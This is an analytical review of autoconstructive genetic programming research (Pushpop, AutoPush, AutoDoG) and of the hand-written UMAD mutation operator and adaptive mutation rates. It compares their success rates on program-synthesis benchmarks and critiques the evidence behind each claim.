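Hardly any random program reproduces well, so at first Pushpop has to fill much of each generation with new random programs. If a generation has 1,024 places and the previous one produced 100 acceptable children, Pushpop adds 924 random programs. A lineage that reproduces dependably can expand quickly at this stage, because most of its competitors leave no children. Spector says that the population has reached reproductive competence when its own children fill the next generation without random additions.

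The padding is a second, less obvious source of variation. Each random program is a new attempt at the solution, and programs can also copy code from the random programs into their children. A solution found before the population becomes competent might therefore come partly from random search, while all later variation has to come from the population itself.

### The ban on clones

Without further rules, exact copying would take over, as it did in the contests between mutating and non-mutating organisms. Suppose the fittest of 1,024 programs always copies itself exactly, and each tournament win yields one child. If chance doesn't eliminate it early, its copies will make up about 63% of the population after ten generations and 98% after twelve.

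Pushpop therefore rejects any child identical to its parent and any duplicates among the children. It also limits the number of children from parents of equal fitness. In the simplest cases these rules make pure copying impossible, so a program can reproduce only if its children differ from it.

However, as Spector notes, the ban covers only exact clones, so near-clones are allowed. A program could satisfy it by giving each child a new random number that the child never uses. All its descendants would then differ in text but behave identically. The two programs that take turns reversing each other would also pass a test that compares children only with their parents, provided no duplicates existed in the same generation.

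The limit on parents of equal fitness makes such tricks less effective. Programs that behave identically get identical scores, so the limit restricts them as a group even if their code differs. But it also restricts programs that reach the same score in different ways. Early in a run, when many programs score equally badly, it may also exclude useful children and so prolong the need for random programs.

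The rules are a substitute for selection on evolvability, but they require children to be different, not better. Barnett, Meister and Rainey's bacteria, by contrast, had to change into one particular form to survive, so selection favored the ability to make a useful change.

### Working reproduction, weak problem-solving

Spector describes reproduction in Pushpop as emerging "ex nihilo", from nothing. A run starts with random programs that cannot fill a generation with their children, and nobody has written their reproduction procedures. If the population reaches reproductive competence, that is enough to show that working reproduction has evolved from random code, without comparing Pushpop to another system.

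Pushpop was much less successful at solving problems, and Spector lists "weak problem-solving power" among its results. The cause may have been the evolved operators, the language, or some other part of the design.

PushGP is the obvious control for Pushpop because it evolves programs in the same language but with hand-written operators. Running both on the same problem under otherwise equal conditions could show how often each solves it. The computing budget would have to include the time Pushpop programs spend building children.

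Later results with PushGP suggest that Push was not the main obstacle. Spector reports that by 2005 PushGP had evolved programs that sort lists, compute factorials and Fibonacci numbers, and solve the parity problem for any number of inputs. But those runs used Push3, and the language had improved since 2001, so the results can't replace a direct comparison.

Comparing Pushpop with PushGP would still not show why Pushpop solves a problem. Reproduction may have improved during the run, or the population may just contain a varied collection of mediocre operators, as any set of self-reproducing programs does. One way to tell would be to take reproductive code from early and late in the run and test both on the same programs. Kumawat and colleagues did something similar when they transplanted evolved mutation rates.

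### How a varied population can stop improving

The ban on clones may prevent the loss of variation that Edmonds first ran into, but a population can, in principle, stay varied and still get no closer to a solution.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a share f of the population has the best fitness found so far, and each tournament win yields one child. A share s of the best programs' children are as good as their parents, and the rest are worse. No child is better, and the less fit programs never have children that reach the top. The chance that a tournament of two includes at least one of the best programs is 1 − (1 − f)², so their share in the next generation is

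f′ = s · (2f − f²)

The fraction f of the population made up of the best programs stops changing when f = 2 − 1/s, where s is the fraction of children that are as good as their parents. If s is 80%, the best programs settle at three-quarters of the population. If s is 60%, they settle at one-third, and the other two-thirds are worse programs that new ones keep replacing. The population then looks active and contains many different programs, but its best fitness never changes.

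When s is one-half or less, the best programs disappear because each has at most two children on average, and on average at most one of them is as good as its parent. In this model, a way of reproducing that makes more than half of the children worse therefore cannot keep the improvements it produces, even if a few children are excellent. Operator B from the earlier example, which makes 95% of children worse, would fail at once.

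The limit depends on the number of children. If the best programs each won seven tournaments instead of two, they could survive with slightly more than one good child in seven, but selection would also remove variety faster. Pushpop is more complicated than this, because a winner may have several potential children and s can evolve. For example, s can rise as selection favours programs whose children differ only trivially from them, and the ban on exact clones does little to stop this.

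### Do adapting populations vary more reliably?

Spector (2002), in *Adaptive populations of endogenously diversifying Pushpop organisms are reliably diverse*, measured how much children differed from their mothers, how many species the population contained and how well the population had adapted. "Endogenously diversifying" means that the variation comes from the programs and not from an outside mutation procedure.

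The task was to find a formula that fits a set of integers. Each run evolved a population of 1,024 programs, with a maximum size of 64, for 2,048 generations. Cloning was banned. A full run tested about 2.1 million programs, roughly 84 times as many as an ordinary GP run with 500 programs and 50 generations.

Populations that adapted to the task had more species than those that did not. The differences between mothers and children also varied less in the adaptive populations, and Spector concluded that these populations produced variation more reliably. He later plotted the number of species against the difference between mother and child, for runs with and without mating instructions. The adaptive populations again had many species, and their mother–child differences fell in a narrow and fairly high range, above the level of near-clones.

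Near-cloning was the obvious way around the rules. If it were the best strategy in Pushpop, the fittest populations should have had the smallest differences between mothers and children, but their differences were larger. The narrow range also fits the model above, in which children that change too much lose what their parents gained. Too little change, though, makes it unlikely that children will find anything new.

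Spector concludes that selection can promote diversity, and suggests that this may help explain how reproduction that produces variety evolved in nature. The data are compatible with that conclusion but do not establish the direction of cause. Selection on problem-solving may have spread the more reliable ways of reproducing, or some populations may have acquired a reliable way by luck and adapted because of it. In the second case, selection would have done little to produce the variety, but the adaptive populations would look the same.

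Spector divided the populations by how well they had adapted, which he did not control. A better test of his conclusion would start runs from identical populations and use normal tournaments in half of them and random winners in the other half. If only the normal tournaments led to many species and steady differences between mothers and children, selection would be the cause. To test whether reproductive code affects adaptation, he would have to give unsuccessful populations the code of successful ones and see whether they then adapted.

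Transplanting a Pushpop program's reproductive code is much harder than transplanting a mutation rate. The instructions that build a child can be scattered through the program, and some may also help to compute the program's answer. If a number the program has just calculated determines what goes into the child, moving the reproductive code without that calculation changes how that code works. Spector found Pushpop's results difficult to analyse, and he designed its successor, AutoPush, to be easier to analyse and better at solving problems.

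## From AutoPush to AutoDoG: autoconstruction on harder problems

Spector and colleagues recall that it was often difficult to understand how Pushpop's solutions worked, partly because a program could use a mate's code to compute its answer as well as to build its children. Pushpop also solved only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples.

AutoPush, which Spector presented in 2010, has no mating, so each program has a single line of ancestors. A program builds a child only after being selected as a parent, which avoids the computation that Pushpop spent on the children of losing programs.

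### Clones, dead ends and error catastrophes

In a 2016 talk, Spector and colleagues listed three hazards for autoconstruction: clones, "deadenders" and error catastrophes. Deadenders are programs whose lineages die out, such as a hypothetical Pushpop program that removed an element from each child until nothing was left. In biology, an error catastrophe occurs when mutation is so heavy that selection cannot preserve what a population has gained. A rule against one hazard can make another worse. For example, if a system bans small changes to get rid of near-clones, more lineages will lose their gains through large changes.

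AutoPush deals with these hazards by looking at a program's ancestry. For each generation of a lineage, it records 1 if performance improved, −1 if it declined and 0 if it stayed the same. It averages these numbers, giving recent generations more weight. It also measures the "discrepancy" between parent and child by counting how often each expression occurs in each program and adding up the differences. If a child has lost one of its parent's two addition instructions and gained a multiplication, each of these changes adds 1.

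AutoPush bars lineages from having children if they have improved too little or if their discrepancy never changes. It also rejects any child identical to one of its ancestors, which excludes the two programs that take turns reversing each other. Among the remaining programs, selection favors those that perform well and those whose lineages are not stagnant. A lineage is stagnant if it has reached a certain length and its performance has not changed during the more recent half of its history.

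These rules come closer than Pushpop's to selecting for evolvability, because they depend on whether a lineage improves and not only on whether it changes. However, they may also remove lineages that improve rarely but by a lot. Operator B from the earlier example, which succeeds once in 20 attempts, could easily fail a test of recent improvement.

AutoPush found the formulas x³ − 2x² − x and x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x³ − 2, which Spector describes as simple successes. Without mating, he could trace how reproduction changed in the lineage that solved the cubic:

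1. An early ancestor made each child by putting one random instruction in front of its own code.
2. Six generations later, a descendant consisted of two blocks of code. It made a child by enclosing each block in parentheses and putting a random instruction in front of each.
3. One of its children solved the problem and inherited this second way of reproducing.

The reproductive code had therefore changed within a successful lineage, and the new version produced the solution. But Spector chose this single lineage because it succeeded, so it does not show that the new method was better than the old one, or that methods changed less in unsuccessful lineages.

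In the abstract of his 2010 chapter, Spector acknowledged that no system with evolving operators had yet shown more practical problem-solving power than standard systems. He still predicted that the most powerful practical GP systems of the future would be autoconstructive, but called the prediction "unsupported". The 2016 talk reviews AutoPush's two goals, marking tractable analysis "yes" and superior problem-solving "maybe".

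### Harrington's structural problems

Kyle Harrington worked with Spector and others on a 2011 study of the dynamics of autoconstruction. *Autoconstructive evolution for structural problems* (Harrington, Spector, Pollack and colleagues, 2012) then compared autoconstruction with PushGP as two artificial problems, Order and Majority, grew larger. Programs in these problems compute nothing and are scored only on the arrangement of their symbols, which come in pairs such as X₁ and not-X₁. Order gives a point for every X that appears before its opposite, and Majority gives a point for every X that appears at least as often as its opposite.

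For example, the sequence X₁, not-X₂, not-X₁, X₂, X₂ scores one point in Order, for X₁, and two in Majority. Researchers can make either problem larger just by adding pairs, which makes both convenient for studying operators, but success on them is weak evidence that a method can write useful programs.

Harrington's programs built their children with a "zipper", a data structure that stores a tree together with a current position in it, much like the marked trees in Edmonds' operator language. According to the 2016 talk, a child could enter the population only if it was not a clone and its error was no higher than before. This rule protects a lineage from error catastrophe, since bad children never replace good programs. But it also stops a lineage from crossing a fitness valley, the obstacle in Clune and colleagues' Avida experiments.

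According to the talk, all the work up to 2012 was still weak at solving problems, and its results were hard to generalise or to compare with ordinary GP.

### How AutoDoG makes a child

AutoDoG, short for Autoconstructive Diversification of Genomes, is the system that Spector and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is PushGP with the hand-written mutation and crossover removed. A single operator replaces them and produces each child as follows:

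1. Lexicase selection picks two parents.
2. The operator makes the genomes of both parents available and runs the program of one of them.
3. The genome on top of the stack at the end of the run becomes the child.
4. The child has to pass a test of its own ability to produce varied children.
5. If it fails, a new random program takes the test in its place. If that also fails, an empty program enters the population.

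**Linear genomes.** Earlier autoconstructive programs had to build children out of nested code. AutoDoG programs work on flat lists of genes in a format called Plush, and the system translates each list into a nested program before running it. Each gene holds an instruction or a value, the number of code blocks that end there, and a marker that can silence the gene. The translation leaves out silenced genes, but they stay in the genome and can pass to descendants.

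Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Push*, gives an example of a nested program:

`( 3 5 integer_lte exec_if ( 1 "yes" ) ( 2 "no" ) )`

It checks whether 3 is less than or equal to 5 and runs the first block if so, which leaves "yes" on the text stack. In Plush, the genome would be the list 3, 5, integer_lte, exec_if, 1, "yes", 2, "no". The translation opens two blocks for exec_if, and markers on "yes" and "no" show where they end. If a child loses the marker on "yes", the first block continues to the end of the list:

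`( 3 5 integer_lte exec_if ( 1 "yes" 2 "no" ) ( ) )`

The child ends with "no" on top of the text stack, although it has the same instructions as its parent. Programs can change these markers and also copy, delete or duplicate genes or replace them with random ones. Any list of genes translates into a valid program, so programs can cut and join genomes anywhere.

The system runs reproduction and testing as separate phases. During reproduction, instructions that read the problem's input do nothing, so a child cannot depend on a particular test case. During testing, the instructions that generate random values for reproduction always return 0 or "false", so the program's answers are repeatable. The same code can therefore behave differently in the two phases. For instance, a program could keep its reproductive code in a branch that runs only when a random truth value is "true". That branch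 would never run during testing, so changes to it would not affect the program's answers.

Lexicase selection goes through the test cases in random order. On each case, it keeps only the remaining programs with the lowest error. The table shows made-up errors for four programs on three cases.

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total error | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 1/3 |
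| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 1/6 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1/2 |

A wins immediately if case 1 comes first, and D wins immediately if case 3 does. If case 2 comes first, C and D tie, and the next case decides between them. B has the lowest total error and would win any tournament based on total error, but lexicase selection never picks it because it is not the best on any case. A has by far the highest total error but becomes a parent a third of the time, so whatever it does well on case 1 stays available to the population.

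Spector and colleagues point to evidence that lexicase selection maintains diversity well, and they think this may matter especially for autoconstruction, which has no hand-written operators to supply variety. Lexicase selection may also help by letting one program have many children. If no other program in a population of 1,000 beat these four on any case, D would be a parent about half the time. It could have hundreds of children, so its lineage could survive even if most of them were failures. A Pushpop program won about two tournaments at most on average, so its lineage soon disappeared if more than half of its children were worse.

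Before a child enters the population, AutoDoG runs it with itself as its mate to produce temporary offspring. These offspring must differ from each other and from the child, and their differences from the child must vary in size. AutoDoG measures this size as the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one program into the other.

This rule is much stricter than Pushpop's ban on clones. A program that reverses its own code fails because its temporary children are identical. The early ancestor in AutoPush's successful lineage would usually fail too, because it added one random instruction to every child, so all its children would differ from it by the same amount. A program that adds a random number of instructions would usually pass.

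But the test doesn't measure whether the differences are useful. A program could pass by adding varying amounts of harmless junk, and its descendants could do the same forever. Spector and colleagues would prefer what they call recursive variance, in which descendants also differ in how they vary their own offspring. They say the test doesn't guarantee this and that they were exploring alternatives.

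They also suggest trying such a test in Avida, whose organisms can contain code that varies their offspring but rarely do.

### Replace Space With Newline

The group tested AutoDoG on 29 programming problems that Helmuth and Spector had collected from introductory textbooks in 2015. The problems include Pig Latin, Scrabble Score, Vector Average and Checksum. Each comes with example inputs and correct outputs, and together they require several data types and control structures such as loops and conditionals. Spector reported in 2015 that PushGP had solved 22 of the 29.

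In Replace Space With Newline, a program receives text and must print it with every space replaced by a line break. It must also return the number of characters that are not spaces or line breaks. For the input "a bc", it should print "a" and "bc" on separate lines and return 3.

Spector, in *Genetic Programming with Autoconstructive Evolution*, shows an evolved solution of size 231. A procedure that repeatedly tries random simplifications, and keeps those that do no harm, reduced it to size 11:

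`( \space \newline in1 string_replacechar print_string "Wx{ " string_last in1 string_removechar string_length )`

The first half replaces the spaces and prints the result. To count the remaining characters, the program needs another space character to remove all the spaces from the input. It takes the last character of the meaningless text "Wx{ ".

AutoDoG solved the problem in about 5–10% of runs, and its solutions also worked on cases outside the training set. Spector and colleagues had never seen a randomly generated program solve it, so random replacements alone probably don't explain these successes. The problem was also harder than any that earlier autoconstructive systems had solved.

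Ordinary GP still succeeded far more often. The best earlier work had a success rate of about 50%, according to the 2016 paper, and PushGP can reach about 95%, according to slides from the same year. At a success rate of 5–10%, a user would need 10 to 20 runs on average to find a solution, compared with two at 50% and about one at 95%. The tests on temporary children also take time, but a few extra executions per child add little if each child must also run on a hundred test cases.

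Browning (2017) argues in *Automating Algorithm Design through Autoconstruction* that the low rate should still count as a success, because AutoDoG automates more of the design and has to learn how to build children as well as how to solve the problem. This explains why the rate is low, but it is little help to someone who only wants the program. It is also hard to judge how much human effort AutoDoG saves, since researchers had to design the genome format, the genome instructions and the diversification test.

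### What changed during a run

For their anecdotal data, Spector and colleagues plotted the distance between parents and children during one successful run of each system. Changes to a gene's instruction and to each of its two markers count separately, so replacing one gene can increase the distance by up to three.

In the PushGP run, distances stayed below about 200 after the effects of the random starting population faded. In the AutoDoG run, half of all distances were below 20 and a quarter were below 5, but some reached nearly 2,500 around generation 100. Genomes could have at most 800 genes, so the largest changes replaced almost the whole genome. The distances also formed distinct clusters, which the researchers attribute to different ways of reproducing.

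Some of these ways of reproducing failed. One group of genomes shrank from about 100 genes around generation 25 to almost none by generation 75, which looks like the dead end in the Pushpop example. Another group grew in steps from about generation 80, reached the maximum length and stayed there for about 50 generations.

The successful lineage began in generation 91, when a random program replaced a child that had failed the diversification test. The random program's descendants kept genomes of around 100 genes until about generation 140. They then split into two branches, one of which slowly grew to nearly 200 genes and produced the solution.

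The plots show that reproduction changed during the run in ways that fixed operators did not allow, but they are much weaker evidence that it improved. The winning lineage began with a random program, so its founder's reproductive code did not come from the previous 90 generations of evolution. Later members of the lineage may have picked up useful code by mating with other lineages, but the plots cannot show how much this contributed. A better way to measure improvement would be to compare the share of children that beat their parents early and late in many runs.

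### The 2017 additions

Spector and Moscovici (2017), in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, reported much better results after three additions to AutoDoG.

They gave programs ready-made operators as instructions. The 2016 version mostly offered instructions that changed one gene or moved pieces of a genome, so a program had to assemble its own procedure to change, for example, a tenth of its genes. The new set includes 13 "uniform" instructions, which go through a whole genome and change each gene with a certain probability. Some add, delete or mutate genes, and one performs crossover. Browning explains that a program sets the rate of uniform addition with the number on top of its decimal stack, so the rate can evolve but the operator itself cannot.

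They also added "entropy", which Spector later renamed "decay". After a program builds a child, the system randomly deletes genes from the child, at a default rate of 0.1. A genome of 100 genes loses about ten on average, and has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of losing none. A lineage that just copies itself would lose half its genes in about seven generations, so a lineage has to keep adding code to survive.

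Entropy departs from Spector's original aims. He had criticised Tierra and Avida for relying on mutation from outside the program, and the 2016 paper warned that applying human-designed mutation to clones would remove the pressure on programs to create variation themselves. Spector and Moscovici reply that entropy only deletes material, so all new genetic material must still come from the programs' own instructions. The distinction is reasonable, but deletion can also improve a program. In the Pushpop example, removing one element turned a program for x² + x into one for x².

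The third addition favours young programs as parents. Each time the system selects a parent, it picks an age limit at random from the ages in the population and considers only programs younger than that limit. A child's age is the age of the parent that built it plus the child's similarity, from 0 to 1, to the parent it resembles more. If the parent that built it has an age of 10, a child that is 90% similar gets an age of 10.9, and one that is 20% similar gets 10.2. Lineages of near-copies therefore age quickly and get fewer chances to reproduce.

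With all three additions, AutoDoG solved Replace Space With Newline within 300 generations in 75% of 20 runs, and all 20 had succeeded by generation 628. It also solved Mirror Image, which asks whether one list of numbers is the reverse of another, in 80% of runs. Spector and Moscovici concluded that autoconstruction could succeed as often and as quickly as ordinary GP.

### Did it match ordinary GP?

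The answer for Replace Space With Newline depends on which results for ordinary GP one uses.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| AutoDoG, 2016 | 5–10% |
| Best earlier work, according to the 2016 paper | about 50% |
| AutoDoG with the 2017 additions, 300 generations | 75% |
| PushGP, according to the 2017 slides, 300 generations | up to about 95% |

AutoDoG succeeded in 15 of 20 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%, which is above the older figure of 50% but below 95%. If the true rate were 95%, the chance of seeing 15 or fewer successes in 20 runs would be about 0.3%. These results show that AutoDoG had become competitive with some versions of PushGP, but the slides' figures suggest that the best version was still more reliable.

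Even the 75% may be somewhat too high. In *Genetic Programming with Push*, Spector says that it came from "one configuration". If the group tried several configurations and reported the best, that one's lead over the others was probably partly luck. A new set of runs with the same settings would correct for this. The 2017 work was published as a three-page abstract, in which Spector and Moscovici describe the results as preliminary.

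The comparison also doesn't show that the evolving operators caused the improvement. Ordinary PushGP could also use random deletion and age-based selection, and because it wasn't tested with them, either might explain much of the gain. The 2016 paper called finding out which of AutoDoG's features mattered "the next order of business", but the 2017 version added more features before anyone had separated the effects of the original ones.

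The ready-made operators also make it less clear what evolution had to discover. Browning reports that the designers disagreed about this. Some thought instructions such as uniform addition gave too much guidance, but without any such building blocks the system would take much longer to find solutions and might not find them at all. A control with the same uniform instructions at fixed rates would show whether evolution added anything beyond a good set of operators.

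### String Differences

The strongest claim for autoconstruction in 2017 was that it had solved a problem ordinary GP could not. In this problem, String Differences, a program receives two pieces of text and prints each position where they differ, along with the two characters there. For "cat" and "cut", counting from zero, it should print "1 a u". Spector and Moscovici reported that ordinary GP had never solved the problem despite many attempts with different settings, while AutoDoG had solved it three times, using the ready-made operators and entropy but not age-based selection.

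The first solution worked in general and used some clever tricks, such as tracking its position in the text by the size of its Boolean stack. It made children with uniform addition at a rate of about 0.0921, close to the deletion rate of 0.1. Addition multiplies a genome's length by 1.0921 on average and deletion then multiplies it by 0.9, so the genome shrinks by about 1.7% per generation and would take 40 generations to halve. An exact balance would need an addition rate of 0.111, since deletion also removes some of the new genes.

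Selection could plausibly explain the near-balance. A lineage with a much lower addition rate would lose its code, and one with a much higher rate would soon reach the maximum length. But one value from one successful program is little evidence, and the balance could partly be a coincidence. The result also closely resembles the self-adaptive mutation rates of evolution strategies. People supplied the procedures for adding and deleting genes, and evolution selected one of the available operators and a number to go with it.

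Spector's later slides, *Genetic Programming with Autoconstructive Evolution*, report that ordinary GP had now solved String Differences once, using an add-and-delete method that he says autoconstruction discovered. "Discovered" overstates it, since the ready-made instructions already included one for uniform addition and deletion. The result was still useful, because the successful program had shown that adding and deleting genes could be enough to solve a problem on which the group's usual operators had failed.

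Autoconstruction solved String Differences first, but ordinary GP has since solved it too, so the claim that only autoconstruction can solve it is out of date. The 2017 slides marked one category of benchmark problem as solved "only with autoconstruction", and Spector (2019), in *Evolving Code*, changed the label to "first with autoconstruction".

These results are not enough to estimate how reliably either method solves the problem. Spector and Moscovici do not say how many runs AutoDoG needed to find its three solutions, and ordinary GP's single solution is too few to estimate a rate. If AutoDoG needed 300 runs, for example, its success rate would be 1%, and another method with the same rate would have a 37% chance of finding no solution in 100 runs.

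### After 2017

Spector and Moscovici planned to use autoconstruction on other unsolved problems and to study how it worked so that they could improve it. Spector's *Publications* page, which has entries up to 2025, lists no later paper with autoconstruction in its title. He continued to present the earlier results in talks. In one of them, *Evolving Code*, he gave the same plans for future work and concluded that evolving evolution is fun and "may someday be useful".

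The group's published work on variation moved to hand-written operators. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector's paper on uniform mutation by addition and deletion (UMAD) won a best paper award in 2018, and in 2024 Ni and Spector published a paper on adaptive mutation rates for program synthesis.

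## A hand-written operator as the rival: uniform mutation by addition and deletion

Uniform mutation by addition and deletion (UMAD) changes programs represented as lists of genes. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, designed it because ordinary mutation replaces genes one for one, so a new gene can appear only where an old one disappears. UMAD instead adds and deletes genes in separate passes. The first pass goes through the parent's genome and, with a fixed probability at each gene, adds a random gene just before or after it. The second goes through the lengthened genome and deletes each gene, old or new, with another fixed probability.

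With an addition rate a and a deletion rate d, a child is on average (1 + a)(1 − d) times as long as its parent. The average length stays the same if

d = a / (1 + a)

Helmuth and colleagues used an addition rate of 0.09, which gives a deletion rate of 0.09/1.09, or 0.0826. On average, a genome of 100 genes grows to 109 and then loses nine. If both rates were 0.09, the genome would shrink by about 0.8% per generation, because deletion also removes some of the new genes.

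This is much more change per generation than PushGP's earlier mutation operator made, which replaced about one gene in 100. Programs can still work after UMAD partly because much of an evolved genome does nothing. Spector simplified one solution from size 231 to 11. If only 11 genes matter, deletion leaves all of them intact about 39% of the time, although an added gene can still do damage.

### More paths to the same program

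Suppose the program ABC has to become ADC, and losing A or C would be fatal. Replacement can exchange B for D directly. UMAD can do the same by adding D and deleting B in one step. It can also take two steps, either deleting B first, which gives AC, or adding D first, which gives ABDC or ADBC. If one of these intermediate programs is fitter than ABC, selection will produce more copies of it, making the second step more likely.

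In his 2019 slides, Spector counted the mutation paths from one short genome to another, allowing only the genes A, B, C and D. One UMAD step could add a gene, delete a gene or do both. To get from ABC to ADC in two steps, replacement has two paths, one through AAC and one through ACC, while UMAD has 15. To get from ABCDA to ADCDA in three steps, replacement has 14 paths and UMAD has 974.

These counts overstate the advantage, because UMAD also allows many more unhelpful mutations. One replacement can turn ABC into nine other programs and one UMAD step can turn it into 41, but each set includes ADC only once. The additional paths help only if the programs along them are good enough to survive, which depends on the problem.

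### The test on 25 problems

Helmuth and colleagues tested UMAD on 25 of the 29 textbook problems, with 100 runs per problem, a population of 1,000 and a limit of 300 generations for most problems. All runs used lexicase selection. They mainly compared UMAD with PushGP's earlier standard operators, which made 70% of children by a form of crossover called alternation, often followed by mutation, and the rest by mutation alone.

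The group also ran ordinary replacement mutation at a rate of 0.09 instead of the usual 0.01, to see how much of any gain came from mutating more. "Shrinking" UMAD used a deletion rate of 0.1, which makes children slightly shorter than their parents on average. The table gives the number of successful runs for some of the problems.

| Problem | Earlier operators | Replacement at 0.09 | UMAD | Shrinking UMAD |
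|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace Space With Newline | 58 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Vector Average | 43 | 82 | 88 | 92 |
| Last Index of Zero | 29 | 72 | 62 | 56 |
| X-Word Lines | 18 | 25 | 61 | 59 |
| Syllables | 24 | 28 | 38 | 48 |
| Double Letters | 1 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Total for all 25 problems | 682 | 886 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| Problems significantly better than earlier operators | – | 6 | 9 | 11 |

None of the new operators did significantly worse than the earlier ones on any problem. UMAD also produced some of the first programs that solved Super Anagrams correctly on unseen cases.

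Most of the gain came from the higher mutation rate. Across the 2,500 runs, UMAD succeeded 318 more times than the earlier operators, and replacement at 0.09 succeeded 204 more times, nearly two-thirds of UMAD's gain. Dropping crossover probably doesn't explain this, because earlier work had found that replacement alone at 0.01 did about as well as the standard mix. On Replace Space With Newline, replacement at the higher rate did slightly better than UMAD. Separating additions from deletions mattered much more on X-Word Lines, where UMAD succeeded 61 times and replacement 25.

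Another version gave each child either additions or deletions, but never both. It had 943 successes in total, including 63 on X-Word Lines, so making both changes in the same step helps a little but isn't essential. A "growing" version of UMAD, with a deletion rate of 0.0652, had only 861 successes. Its genomes grew by about 2% per generation until they reached the maximum length, and the system then replaced children that exceeded it with random programs.

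Adding crossover back did not help. When half of the children came from alternation and half from UMAD, successes fell from 87 to 62 on Replace Space With Newline and from 88 to 74 on Vector Average, and hardly changed on Syllables. PushGP's standard operators had therefore been a weak baseline for any system with evolving operators, since a person could improve on them considerably by raising one parameter and leaving out crossover.

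### The evolved rate and the hand-written one

AutoDoG's first solution to String Differences had used almost the same operator a year earlier. With its addition rate of 0.0921 and the imposed deletion rate of 0.1, children averaged 0.983 times the length of their parents. For shrinking UMAD, the ratio is 1.09 × 0.9, or 0.981.

Helmuth and colleagues present UMAD as a way around the limits of replacement, call their rates "mostly arbitrary" and do not discuss autoconstruction. Spector comes closest to crediting autoconstruction in his 2017 slides, where he remarks that ordinary GP had solved String Differences with an add-and-delete method taken from it. He does not name UMAD there, and his 2019 slides treat UMAD and autoconstruction as separate topics. The evolved operator may have inspired UMAD, but these statements do not establish it.

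The similar rates are not strong evidence of a link either. People chose the deletion rate of 0.1 in both cases, and a lineage that survives at that deletion rate will probably add genes at a similar rate.

String Differences would have been the best problem for comparing the two approaches, but Helmuth and colleagues left it out as one of four problems that had never been solved. However, Spector and Moscovici had reported three autoconstructive solutions to it in 2017. UMAD's success rate on it would have shown whether a fixed operator of this kind was enough to solve it.

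AutoDoG and UMAD can be compared only roughly on the Replace Space With Newline problem. AutoDoG solved it in 15 of 20 runs and UMAD in 87 of 100, both within 300 generations. According to a two-proportion test, equally good systems would show a gap at least this large about 17% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

The 15 successes are also compatible with the earlier operators' 58% success rate, so we can't tell from them whether AutoDoG was better than the old operators or worse than the new one. Researchers would need about 160 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 75% and 87%.

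The results on Mirror Image favour UMAD more clearly. UMAD solved the problem in all 100 runs, while AutoDoG solved it in 80% of its runs. If AutoDoG's figure also comes from 20 runs, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Replacement at a rate of 0.09 also solved the problem in every run.

### Adapting UMAD's rate during the run

No single addition rate suits every problem. When Helmuth and colleagues doubled the rate from 0.09 to 0.18, successes fell from 38 to 13 on Syllables and from 61 to 17 on X-Word Lines, but rose slightly on Replace Space With Newline. Halving the rate from 0.09 to 0.045 raised successes on Syllables from 38 to 50 and lowered them on Vector Average from 88 to 75, though neither change was significant.

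A user who needs one program has little reason to find the best rate through hundreds of runs. Ni and Spector (2024), in *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis*, therefore adjust the rate within a run. They use a multi-armed bandit, a method named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Here the machines are ranges of UMAD rates between about 0.00005 and 1. The controller works as follows:

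1. It starts with random rates and shifts over five generations to rates near the one with the best estimate. After that, it still picks a random rate 1% of the time.
2. It measures how much each child improves on its parent.
3. It finds the largest improvement among the last 100 children made with rates in the same range, and uses it to update the estimate for that range.

The ranges overlap, so each child also provides information about nearby rates. Five bandits with different learning speeds learn from every child, and the system picks one of them at random to choose each rate.

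The controller measures improvement on a logarithmic scale, so that one very bad result doesn't outweigh a good one. Suppose a parent has an error of 99 on each of two test cases, and its child has errors of 0 and 199. The total error rises from 198 to 199, but the average of log(1 + error) falls from 4.61 to 2.65, so the child counts as a large improvement. This suits lexicase selection, which can choose a program that does very well on only some cases.

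To check the scoring, Ni and Spector made 1,000 extra children per generation at each of five mutation rates, from 0.01 to 1, and kept them out of the search. Mutation made children worse on average at every rate on all six problems, so a controller that used averages would drive the rate toward zero. Ranking the rates by the best of 100 children gave a different order, as it would for operators A and B. High rates generally did better while the population's solutions were poor, and lower rates did better as the solutions improved.

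The main experiment compared the controller against a fixed rate of 0.1 and against self-adaptive rates like those in evolution strategies. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 50.

| Problem | Fixed rate of 0.1 | Bandit | Self-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Average | 45 | 27 | 16 |
| Syllables | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Replace Space With Newline | 47 | 43 | 23 |
| GCD | 6 | 1 | 2 |
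| Fuel Cost | 21 | 29 | 23 |
| Fizz Buzz | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 137 | 130 | 71 |

Self-adaptation, the only one of the three methods in which evolution sets the rate, did worst overall. Its rates rose at first and then fell to very low values, as they did in the Avida experiments. The bandit avoided this but did not beat the fixed rate. It had more successes on three problems, but none of these differences is significant by a two-proportion test, while its loss on Vector Average is clearly significant.

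The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bandit, because earlier experiments on similar problems had already shown that a rate of about 0.1 works well, while the bandit had to find a suitable rate from scratch in every run. It could be more useful in a new field where nobody knows a good rate, although its designers still had to choose its memory of 100 children and several other settings.

Ni and Spector also tested the methods on eight formula-finding problems, again with 50 runs per problem. The fixed rate succeeded in 290 of the 400 runs, the bandit in 260 and self-adaptation in 141. Kumar and colleagues' method, which scores each rate by the best child in a group, succeeded in only 151, and its rates kept rising. Ni and Spector suspect that very high UMAD rates all produce nearly random programs, so their scores were too similar to steer the method back to moderate rates. Scoring by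 the best child therefore doesn't guarantee a good rate when the solutions are programs.

### Adaptive operators since 2024

The fixed rate has remained in use. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) compared PushGP with the language model GPT-4o. It ran PushGP with the settings that had performed best on the benchmark problems, which included UMAD at a rate of 0.09 and no crossover.

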